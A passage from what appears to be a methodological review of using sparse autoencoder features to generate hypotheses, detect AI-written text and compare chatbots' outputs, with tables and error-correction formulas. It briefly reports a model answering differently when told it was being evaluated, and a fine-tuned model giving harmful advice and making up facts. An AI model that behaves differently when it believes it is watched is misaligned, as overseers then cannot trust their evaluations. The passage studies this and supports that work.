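The final measurement uses the written label, not the feature's activation. If the feature fails to activate on half the headlines that express surprise, GPT-4o-mini can still find them. If the label describes the feature badly but happens to name something that predicts clicks, the finding about clicks is still valid.

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the switch from feature to label can cost. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Let $m$ be the smaller of two shares: the texts activating the feature that fit the label, and the texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Let $q$ be the share of texts without the property, judged by the feature or by the label, whichever is smaller. Then

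$$|S_{\text{label}} - S_{\text{feature}}| \le \frac{1 - m}{q}$$

Suppose a feature separates the outcomes by 0.30. If $m$ and $q$ are both 0.9, the limit is 0.11, so the label must separate them by at least 0.19. If $m$ is only 0.7 and $q$ is still 0.9, the limit is 0.33, and the label might not predict the outcomes at all.

The wording of a label can greatly affect the results. In restaurant reviews, one feature had two labels, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" and a vaguer one about the restaurant responding to a complaint. GPT-4o-mini's codes explained 10% of the variance in star ratings with the first label and 0.3% with the second.

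The team compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and then labels the network's units, HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from examples, and BERTopic groups texts into topics. Each method produced 20 hypotheses. One task was to predict which of two headlines got more clicks, using experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. Another was to predict a speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress of 2005–07.

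| Method | Headlines: significant hypotheses | Headlines: AUC | Speeches: significant hypotheses | Speeches: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.70 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 8 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.68 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 10 | 0.64 |

HypotheSAEs found many more distinct predictors, but its overall predictions were only slightly better than the next best method's. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, compared with about $70 and 15 hours for NLParam.

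HypotheSAEs also added to what researchers had found by counting phrases. An earlier study of Congress had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, which predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs proposed 100 hypotheses, and adding the 33 significant ones to the phrases raised the AUC to 0.74. For example, the phrase list shows that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, while the matching hypothesis is that they criticised oil companies.

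A phrase can predict an outcome without explaining it. For example, "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural request, was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speech. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so this probably reflects who was running the sessions rather than what Republicans believed. GPT-4o-mini's codes also need checking. When tested against topic labels that people had already assigned, the codes matched the five target topics with average F1 scores of 0.58 on Wikipedia articles and 0.67 on congressional bills.

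### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the conflicting results about SAEs by distinguishing detection from discovery. In a detection task, the researcher already knows the concept and wants to find it in texts. SAEs are at a disadvantage there, because their features contain less information than the activations they summarise, and there are many other ways to detect a known concept. In a discovery task, the researcher doesn't yet know the concept and needs a long list of candidates to search, which ordinary classifiers don't provide. They argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovery, even if they are worse at detection.

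Their argument depends partly on how errors affect the results. If a feature for surprise misses many surprising headlines, a count based on the feature is wrong. The misses do less harm in discovery, because the researcher can use the feature's label to code the texts again without the activations.

Checking the label afterwards catches false leads, though it doesn't find properties that the SAE missed. If an SAE has no feature for a property, or its feature is inactive on most of the relevant texts, the property never makes the list and no later step reveals that it is missing. Discovery therefore depends on SAE quality more than the argument implies, particularly when a researcher wants to report that two chatbots do *not* differ in some way.

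Researchers can also make discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the punctuation problem in the AI-text dataset through an SAE feature. They then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was most active on punctuation, so they could have discovered the problem without the SAE. An SAE feature also led them to mislabeled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but logistic regression could identify such sentences too. They concede that an ordinary classifier reveals only its single most relevant pattern, while an SAE can separate several.

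The case for using SAEs for discovery also rests on comparisons with older language models. Movva and colleagues argue that asking a language model for hypotheses works poorly because it can consider only a few examples at once and reasons imperfectly about them. They tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Current models can read far more text at once and reason much better, so the SAE's lead may have shrunk, both in generating hypotheses and in finding differences between chatbots.

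Hedging is a known concept, so a researcher who wants to count it and has a codebook and a few hundred coded answers should start with an ordinary classifier or an LLM judge. A single SAE feature will probably do worse. An SAE is more likely to help before the codebook is written, by suggesting forms of hedging that nobody had thought to include.

### Detecting AI-written text

Whether a language model wrote a text is a known property, so the detector that Dugan and colleagues published in October 2026 is a harder case for this view. They trained a logistic regression on SAE features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, using 610,000 documents by people and by 41 language models. One version used Google DeepMind's original SAEs, and another used SAEs with further training on the detection texts. The main comparisons were a Gemma model fine-tuned for the task and a classifier based on about 930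 statistics of style, such as punctuation and parts of speech. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

| Detector | Texts like the training data | New texts, COLING | New texts, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Original SAEs | 91.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| SAEs with further training | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Style statistics | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The fine-tuned model was best on familiar texts, but the SAE features were more accurate on new ones, by a wide margin on the COLING test set. It isn't clear that the SAE caused this advantage. The main comparisons do not include an ordinary probe on the same original Gemma activations, the most important baseline in the dispute over classification. Fine-tuning may have made Gemma rely on quirks of the training texts, in which case an ordinary probe on the original model might have been just as accurate on new texts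 as the SAE features.

Dugan and colleagues mainly wanted a detector that people can inspect, so they also tried using only features whose labels scored above 0.7 on an automatic test. On the COLING test set, this lowered F1 from 88.9 to 80.9 with the original SAEs but left it at 92.2 with the further-trained SAEs. Of the labels they checked informally, about half were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

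The researchers also tested the labels by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one labelled property at a time. They then compared the change in the detector's output with that feature's importance in the detector. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 on academic peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 on more varied texts.

Many of the most useful features in the peer reviews respond to single words or formatting. One feature, for the word "thorough", was active in about 80,000 AI-written reviews and 10,000 human ones. Another, for "seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion, was active in about 60,000 human reviews and 1,100 AI-written ones. AI reviewers may hedge in other ways, since a feature for "potential", which can also soften a criticism, was far more common in their reviews. Features like these are legitimate evidence of who wrote a review if they hold up in other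 texts, but showing that one group hedges less would require checking the other ways of expressing it.

### Features inside LLM judges

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026), Haldar, Cho and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Three experts had already rated each summary. The researchers recorded the judge's SAE features at the last token before it gave its rating. They kept the 42 to 87 features per criterion that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated well or badly.

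They then trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' median rating, once from these features and once from the model's full activations. The table shows agreement with that rating on 320 held-out summaries, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives more weight to larger differences.

| Judge and criterion | Judge's own rating | Full activations | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
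| Gemma, coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, fluency | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, coherence | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, consistency | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, fluency | −0.11 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, relevance | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The selected features beat the judge's own rating in seven of eight cases. Some of this advantage comes from training on expert ratings, which the judges did not have. When the team trained on the judges' output in the same way, agreement improved but remained lower than with the features. The negative fluency scores may be partly due to the prompt, since the team instructed the judges to look for formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

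The features and the full activations performed about equally well, and only Qwen's lead on consistency was clearly larger than the sampling error. This is a better result for SAEs than Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark would suggest, since a few dozen features were enough. But even the best alpha, 0.69, supports only tentative conclusions.

Haldar and colleagues looked up the existing labels for Gemma's selected features and found references to numbers and code, but nothing about the quality of a summary. This may be because the judge was about to write a digit, so some of the features may respond to numbers and differ according to which rating is coming. A researcher who relied on labels would have missed these features when searching for "coherence", or discarded them after reading their labels.

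## Studies that compare the outputs of released models

*Model diffing* means searching for systematic differences between models, here by comparing their answers to the same prompts. SAEs should suit this task because its aim is discovery, but someone still has to check each proposed difference, and researchers have checked them in very different ways.

### Comparing chatbots through one reader model

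Jiang and colleagues pass every chatbot's answers through the same reader model, Llama 3.3 70B. They use a 65,536-feature SAE that Goodfire trained on a million chatbot conversations. Because the reader is the same, measured differences between chatbots can't come from using different instruments, though the reader may still be less accurate on one chatbot's answers than on another's. The method also works for closed models, because researchers need only the text of their answers.

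To find what sets one model apart from several others, they follow these steps:

1. Give all the models the same 1,000 prompts.
2. For each feature, calculate the share of each model's answers in which it is active. Take the target model's share and subtract the highest share among the other models.
3. Keep up to 200 features with the largest differences and write new labels for them.
4. Have a language model condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses about the target model.
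5. Have an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide whether each hypothesis applies to each answer. A hypothesis counts as valid if the judge's shares differ by more than one percentage point.

The team first tested the features on texts with known differences: film descriptions from different genres and chatbot answers in different tones. GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five features with the true difference and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related label and 0 for an unrelated one. The SAE features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When the team instead asked GPT-5 to describe the main difference between two sets of texts, its descriptions scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the SAE did worse on genres and about as well on tones.

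These scores are rough. For the "organized" tone, the feature with the largest difference had a label about transitions between questions and answers, and that label scored only 0.5. But the instruction for that tone was to write answers as an FAQ, so the feature probably did reflect the change.

The team then compared ten models released in 2025. These are some of the differences that the judge confirmed, in percentage points over the closest other model:

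| Target model | Hypothesis from SAE features | Difference | Closest other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help | 46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Asks for more context or details | 45.6 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Adds a disclaimer about reliability or subjectivity | 20.4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in a table | 38.1 | Qwen3-235B Thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains garbled characters | 35.4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking |
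| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with "Of course!" or similar | 50.9 | Qwen3-235B |

The paper's main finding is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other nine models. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton asked how many had "left the basket", Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket, offered several interpretations and asked for more context.

The size of this difference is less clear. In a summary of the results, it is 20 points for clarifying ambiguities, but it is 45.6 for the closest match in the full list of hypotheses, asking for more context. In an earlier post about the project, Nick and Lily described Grok-4 as more careful to state its assumptions and explore nuanced interpretations. Asking a question, stating an assumption and adding a disclaimer are different behaviors that would normally have separate codes in a codebook.

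Two methods without an SAE found much the same thing about Grok-4. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash described how the models' answers to each prompt differed. The researchers summarised these descriptions in one method and clustered them in the other. The clustering method put Grok-4's lead in inviting further interaction at 46.1 points. Neither method listed the garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers. Those characters might come from how the answers were stored rather than from the model.

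On average, the SAE's hypotheses had larger differences than those from the other two methods. The judge also confirmed a larger share of them in comparisons of many models, but the shares were similar in comparisons of only two.

The SAE method also used fewer tokens to generate hypotheses. It used 3.5 million for the comparisons among ten models, while the other methods used 25.3 and 27.5 million. For a comparison of two models, it used 0.7 million, against 1.7 and 1.3 million. The difference grows with the number of models because the reader processes each answer only once. These figures exclude the judge's tokens, and the judge may have to make 100,000 decisions to check ten hypotheses on ten models' answers.

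Some confirmed differences have more than one possible explanation. When the team told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, the share of its answers to programming problems that were structured step by step rose by about 22 points. But telling it that it was in deployment raised the share by about 18 points. The answers might have changed because the model had a system prompt at all, not because the prompt mentioned an evaluation.

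### Trends across OpenAI models and a phrase from training data

Jiang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and looked for features that became more frequent with every release. Five random numbers are in rising order one time in 120, so up to about 550 of the 65,536 features could pass this test by chance. They kept the 50 with the largest increases and had the judge recount the properties those features suggested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

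According to the judge, each new model gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models also offered personalised follow-ups. Longer answers would have more room for both.

In a related search, the team looked for features in prompts and answers that increasingly occurred together. From about 70 pairs they chose, largely out of interest, one suggesting that the models personify objects more when users ask them to play a character. They had GPT-4o write 185 new role-play prompts, and the judge found that the behavior increased across the models and that GPT-5 did it almost every time. This is better evidence than a recount of the original answers, because the new prompts played no part in suggesting the hypothesis.

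The most convincing confirmation concerns Tulu 3, an open model whose training data are public. In 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the answers. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct" in answers to maths problems. The team wrote new problems and found that Tulu 3 used the sentence most when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even for some coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which lacks Tulu's training, never used it. Anyone can check this with a text search, without relying on a feature or a judge.

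### Which texts and readers work best

Jiang and colleagues also used features to search for texts with a given property, such as answers that repeat themselves. They chose features whose labels fit the query and ranked the texts by how strongly those features were active. The main alternative had a language model write phrases that might occur in such texts, then looked for texts with similar embeddings. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 if every relevant text comes first:

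| Texts | Phrases and embeddings | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 |

The team concludes that the SAE works better on text like its training data. The results for chatbot answers and reasoning traces fit this. But the SAE did worse on chatbot prompts, which its training data also contain, and did well on short stories. The evidence is better for a narrower claim about labels. When the team wrote new labels using passages from the Pile and from chatbot conversations, retrieval improved on texts similar to those passages.

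The SAE was especially good at finding texts that show a property without mentioning it. For the query about repetition, ordinary embeddings found text that discussed repetition, while the SAE found answers that kept repeating themselves.

A larger reader model helped only with some texts. The team compared SAEs for an 8B and a 70B Llama model, using 100 features that were each active in more than a tenth of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash coded the same texts using the features' labels, and the researchers calculated F1 between its codes and the features'. With new labels, the 70B model had a significantly higher median F1 than the 8B model on GPT-5's answers, but not on biology abstracts or the Pile. In a separate test, SAEs for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B were notably worse at recovering known differences.

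This F1 test, which uses a language model as the standard, is the closest Jiang and colleagues come to validating individual features. They do not report having people code any of the answers in their comparisons of released models.

### A direct comparison with a method that uses no SAE

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares the SAE method with an improved version of the clustering method. Both methods generated hypotheses from two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. An LLM judge tested these hypotheses on answers to 500 other prompts.

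They also changed the SAE method to give the reader model the user's prompt along with the answer, because an answer such as "Yes, you should do it" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. Like Yan and colleagues, they pool activations only over the text the model wrote. Including the prompt probably matters most for properties such as harmful advice, but they do not report how the method performs without the prompt.

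Kempf and colleagues also gave their judge more information. Jiang and colleagues' judge read one answer at a time, without the prompt. Kempf and colleagues showed theirs the prompt and both answers in random order, and asked which answer, if either, fitted the hypothesis better. They didn't tell it which model the hypothesis favored.

They summarise its decisions with two numbers. *Frequency*, $f$, is the share of prompts on which the judge chooses one of the answers. *Accuracy*, $a$, is the share of those choices that match the hypothesis. The difference between correct and incorrect choices, as a share of all prompts, is then

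$$d = f\,(2a - 1)$$

Behaviors that differ in important ways can have the same $d$. A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts and always comes from the predicted model has $d = 0.10$. So does one that appears on every prompt but comes from the predicted model only 55% of the time. A safety researcher might care much more about the rare behavior if it is harmful.

#### Two models with known changes

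One comparison used Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of it fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such fine-tuning tends to make a model give harmful advice on other topics too. Both methods found the harmful advice. The clustering method's hypothesis was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). A broader hypothesis from the SAE, which also covered overconfident and oversimplified advice, applied to 17.2% of the prompts with 96.5% accuracy.

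Only the clustering method reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, at 68 tokens on average compared with 496, and that the model made up facts. The SAE method found patterns more specific to finance, such as advice to pursue aggressive growth.

The SAE method probably missed the change in length because features describe individual tokens in context, and no single token makes an answer short. The method can still detect length indirectly. In the next comparison, one of its hypotheses linked shorter answers to the end-of-text marker.

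That comparison used Gemma 2 9B and a version fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, but they did find that the fine-tuning had also made the model's answers shorter and more repetitive.

Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the prompts were suitable for eliciting the assumption. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 as suitable. The team sampled 200 answers from each model for each of these prompts, and the judge found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts also showed no clear difference between the models. Yet the fine-tuned model did make the assumption when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. A finding of no difference therefore applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

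The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labeled answers inconsistently. Two answers about travel to Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female user. A clearer coding rule might have helped, since the construct is vague in cases like this.

#### Two versions of Gemini

The third comparison was between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more tables. To check this, the researchers searched for table formatting, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Only the SAE method explicitly reported that the preview used more mathematical notation. The share of answers with equations in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, was 5.2% for the stable version and 11.1% for the preview.

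The direct count also provides a check on the judge. For the clustering method's hypothesis about tables, frequency was 11.4% and accuracy 96.5%, which gives a difference of about 10.6 points, compared with 13.2 points from the direct count. The two figures are reasonably close, although tables should be one of the easiest things for a judge to recognise.

Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and the judge accepted more of the clustering method's hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues found the SAE's clearest advantage when comparing many models at once, while Kempf and colleagues compared only two at a time and used a better alternative, so the results don't really conflict.

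### Why the SAE method names symbols

The methods differed mainly in how abstract their descriptions were. One hypothesis from the clustering method was that the Gemini preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Three language models rated the abstractness of each hypothesis from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (general behavior). Across the three comparisons, the average ratings were between 3.8 and 4.3 for the clustering method and between 2.4 and 3.5 for the SAE method.

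This follows from how each method works. When an answer contains a table, features for its vertical bars activate, and the labelling model receives passages with those bars marked, so its label is unlikely to mention that the table makes a comparison easier to read. In the clustering method, a language model reads two complete answers and can describe their organisation, length or purpose. Yan and colleagues also used language-model summaries alongside SAE features, because the summaries revealed changes in strategy that were hard to detect from activations.

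Kempf and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a third method, which looks for the tokens where two models' predictions differ most. They mostly found formatting differences, such as one model using headings where the other used bold text.

The SAE method's hypotheses may be less interesting but easier to confirm, because they are more specific. Anyone can count the vertical bars in an answer, whereas checking whether an answer is "narrative-driven" takes a human coder or a judge.

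*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) applies an SAE to existing texts rather than to models' answers. For each word, the SAE receives an embedding of the word in context and the probability that each of two models assigned to it. Its features are therefore groups of contexts in which one model may predict better than the other, such as "were" after "if you". Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the features, and Tjuatja and Neubig corrected or discarded the bad labels.

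They then tested eight predictions about which strings Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B would produce more often. In 500 texts from each model, six predictions had a p-value below 0.05, including that Llama would use more tabs and OLMo more commas. Only three of the six would pass a strict correction for running eight tests. The result still shows, without using an LLM judge, that some differences in what the models predict carry over to what they write.

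### Sixty models and a codebook

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, September 2026) reports how 60 released models from 13 companies responded when a user kept pressing them over four turns. For example, one user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and another wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. The study did not use an SAE, and its methods are much closer to traditional content analysis.

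Parikh read 40 transcripts, drafted a codebook, revised it once after comparing coders' decisions, then froze it. One code records whether the model held its position or gave it up. Another 17 describe how it did so, such as by naming the user's feelings or citing its own rules. Six language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI coded every transcript and had to quote the passage that supported each code. A code counted if at least three of the six models applied it.

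Three people, including Parikh, independently coded 50 transcripts that had not supplied examples for the codebook. Agreement on the 17 codes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46 among the people and 0.66 among the models. Even the models' 0.66 is just below the usual cut-off for tentative conclusions. On the simpler question of whether the model in the transcript held its position, each of the six coding models agreed well with Parikh's labels for 198 transcripts, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91.

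Parikh also ruled on the cases where people and models disagreed. This raised alpha among the people's codes to 0.79 and agreement between his own codes and the models' majority to 0.83. He points out that these figures are partly circular, since at least three models had already proposed 112 of the 113 codes he added to the people's transcripts.

Several of the companies whose models Parikh studied had also made the models that coded the transcripts, so a Claude coder, for example, might be too generous to Claude. Parikh removed the company names from the transcripts and repeated the analysis three times, leaving out one company's coders each time. The company that made a model accounted for 59% of the variation between models in how often they held their position while naming the user's feelings with all six coders, and 57% without Anthropic's coders. Random groupings would account for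 about 16% on average.

This check can't reveal a mistake that all the coders make. But simple text searches for expressions of empathy and for models' references to themselves gave similar rankings of the models, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.75.

Some uncertainty remains because human coders could read the same definition differently. Anthropic's models had the highest rate of naming feelings, and the language-model coders applied this code to all ten Anthropic transcripts among the 50. Two human coders applied it to nine each, but Parikh, who wrote the definition and trained them, had originally applied it to only three.

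Parikh found that newer models gave up their position less often, while the way they held it depended more on the company. After freezing the codebook, he wrote six more scenes and registered his predictions for them in advance. In these scenes, newer models again gave in less often, and four of the six differences between companies reappeared. Of the studies here, this is the fullest test of whether findings hold in new situations, although Parikh wrote all the scenes and decided what each model should have done.

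### Confirmed hypotheses and validated features

The studies differ a lot in who or what confirmed their findings:

| Study | Source of the categories | Confirmation | New texts | Human coding of model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | SAE features | LLM judge | For some case studies | None reported |
| Kempf and colleagues | SAE features or a language model | LLM judge, with direct counts for tables and equations | Yes | None reported |
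| Tjuatja and Neubig | SAE features | String counts | Yes | Not needed for strings |
| Parikh | One person's codebook | Six language models, with text searches for two codes | Yes | Three people, 50 transcripts |

Confirming a hypothesis from an SAE with an LLM judge doesn't validate the feature behind it. Suppose a hedging feature is active on 40 of chatbot A's 100 answers and 20 of chatbot B's 100. A judge finds hedging in 35 of A's answers and 25 of B's, which confirms that A hedges more. But the difference measured with the feature is 20 answers, twice the judge's 10, and the feature may have been active on answers that don't hedge.

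In Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, the judge's measurements are even less closely tied to any one feature, because a language model writes new labels and may merge several features into one hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Flash measured the 45.6 points for Grok-4 using a written description, and the features were used only to suggest what to measure, as in HypotheSAEs.

In the retrieval query for answers that ask the user questions, a behavior close to Grok-4's requests for context, the SAE scored 0.159 and the alternative method scored 0.499. The chosen features were poor at finding such answers, though they may not be the ones that led to the Grok-4 finding. That finding could be correct even if no single feature measures the behavior well.

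The judge also needs validating, because its count can depend heavily on the hypothesis's wording. Jiang and colleagues compared LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna, the model it was fine-tuned from, and described what looks like the same habit in two ways. The habit was 8.6 percentage points more common in LLaVA-NeXT when described as inserting nonsensical words such as "everybody" or "nobody", and 15.9 points more common when described as appealing to common knowledge. The one-point rule for a valid difference is also very lenient. One hypothesis about Gemini 2.5 Pro passed with a difference of 1.2 points, or 12 answers in 1,000, when tested on the same answers that had suggested it.

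Blind coding by people can test a machine judge as well as a feature. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), a study of how AI agents in senior roles use material from subordinates, three people labelled 100 rulings, 100 reports and 30 reviews blind. The labellers disagreed with one another, so the researchers estimated how often each would change the judge's labels for the rulings and reports, then recalculated the main results separately for each labeller. This calculation assumes that the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on every model's output.

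## How coding errors distort comparisons between models

A feature that makes mistakes can still give a fair comparison of two chatbots if it makes each kind of mistake equally often on both. If its error rates differ, the counts can differ even when the chatbots behave in the same way. The share of answers on which a feature activates depends on the true share and on the feature's sensitivity and specificity:

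observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

With $p$ for the observed share, $t$ for the true share, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, this is

$$p = t\,s + (1-t)(1-c)$$

The first term covers the hedged answers that the feature detects, and the second covers its false alarms.

Suppose chatbots A and B both hedge in 10% of their answers. A hedging feature has the same sensitivity on both, but its specificity is lower on B's answers:

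| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of hedged answers | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Hedged answers detected | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| False alarms | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Observed share | 12.5% | 21.5% |

The whole gap of nine points comes from false alarms. A researcher who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

$$t = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

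This gives 0.075 / 0.75 for A and 0.065 / 0.65 for B, or 10% for both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for LLM judges. The correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect feature and 0 for one whose activations are unrelated to hedging.

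The comparison is fair without correction if the feature has the same sensitivity and the same specificity on both chatbots' answers. This means it activates at the same rate on both chatbots' hedging answers, and at the same rate on both chatbots' non-hedging answers. The observed gap is then $J$ times the true gap. If both chatbots had A's error rates, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 15, which is too small but in the right direction. Reading only the answers that activate the feature is not enough to check whether the error rates match, because the share of correct activations also depends on how often each chatbot hedges.

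False positives distort comparisons most when a property is rare, because nearly every answer lacks the property and could be wrongly flagged. If 1% of each chatbot's answers contained harmful advice, a feature with the error rates in the table would flag 5.8% of A's answers and 15.7% of B's.

Correcting both chatbots with the same error rates can make the comparison less accurate. If the researcher used the average specificity of 0.90 for both, the corrected shares would be 3.6% and 16.4%, and the false gap would grow from 9 points to about 13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which LLM judges marked answers to exam-style questions with known correct answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. That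 judge's $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

### Why error rates may differ between chatbots

No published study appears to have measured an SAE feature's sensitivity and specificity separately on different chatbots' answers. But researchers have measured some likely causes of differences in these rates between chatbots, and answer length has the most predictable effect.

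Suppose a feature is wrongly active on each token with probability $r$, independently of the other tokens. Under maximum pooling with a threshold of zero, it miscodes an unhedged answer of $n$ tokens with probability

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If each token has a probability of $r = 0.001$ of being wrongly flagged as hedging, at least one token will be flagged in 6.6% of 68-token answers and 39% of 496-token answers. These are the average answer lengths for the two Qwen models that Kempf and colleagues compared. So two models that never hedged could differ by 32 points in the share of their answers coded as hedged.

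The independence assumption probably exaggerates the error. If false activations came in runs of ten tokens, they would start in about a tenth as many places, and the two rates would fall to roughly 0.7% and 4.8%. The longer answers would still be about seven times as likely to be miscoded. Length can also raise sensitivity. A feature that detects each hedge 60% of the time would find 60% of the answers with one hedge but 94% of those with three.

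These percentages are calculated, but there is also some direct evidence about length. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that help identify AI-written text. Two of them, one for GPT-3.5 and later models and one for the BLOOM family, were very sensitive to sentence length. The team summed each feature's activations over the whole text, which by itself makes values grow with length, so we can't infer the false-alarm rate under maximum pooling from this result.

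The evidence on language is more direct, because Karne measured how often features miss the same content when it is written in English, Russian or Serbian. If one chatbot replies in the user's language and another switches to English, a feature's sensitivity could differ between them for that reason alone.

The link between formatting and coding errors is mostly inferred. We know that a new format can change which features are active, and that chatbots format their answers differently. Some hedging features would probably react to a heading such as "Note" or "Caveats", but nobody seems to have measured how many false positives this causes for each chatbot. The same is true of phrases that a chatbot uses often, such as "You may use either pan".

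Coding errors may also differ between models because some models' outputs are less like the SAE's training text. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE that learned its features from chatbot conversations published in 2023, and some of the models they compared, such as Grok-4, came out in 2025. The SAE could be less accurate on newer styles of writing, but their experiments did not test this.

Kuznetsov and colleagues found that a feature's usefulness for detecting AI-written text can depend heavily on which model wrote it. Two features that separated AI-written from human text for many models did worse than chance on older ones such as Flan and T0. They interpret one of these features as responding to excessive complexity, and the older models may have written less complex text. If so, the feature could still be right as a code for complexity, even though it would be wrong as a code for "written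 by AI".

### Adjusting for length and other differences

A researcher can adjust for length by counting active tokens per thousand tokens. In the example above, the false-alarm rate would then be one per thousand for both models. But this rate measures how densely a chatbot hedges, so it doesn't suit a question about how many of its answers contain a warning. One hedging token gives a 68-token answer a rate of about 15 per thousand and a 496-token answer a rate of about 2, although both hedge once.

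Researchers could also cut all answers to the same length. This gives the feature the same number of chances to err in each answer, but it removes what tends to come late in long answers, such as a closing disclaimer or an offer of further help. Dropping long answers altogether is riskier. Jiang and colleagues used only texts under 2,048 tokens because of a limit in the interface to their SAE. If one chatbot exceeded such a limit much more often than another, the remaining answers would not represent both equally well.

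In matching, the researcher keeps the answers whole and compares two answers to the same prompt only if their lengths are similar. This works well if the chatbots' answer lengths overlap a lot. With averages of 68 and 496 tokens, few pairs would qualify, and those few would probably come from unusual prompts.

A researcher who wants to use all the answers can treat length as a *covariate*, a variable to hold constant in the analysis. For example, a feature might be active on 10% of short answers and 40% of long answers, whichever chatbot wrote them. If 80% of A's answers are short and 80% of B's are long, the feature is active on 16% of A's answers and 34% of B's overall, but the two chatbots do not differ within either length group.

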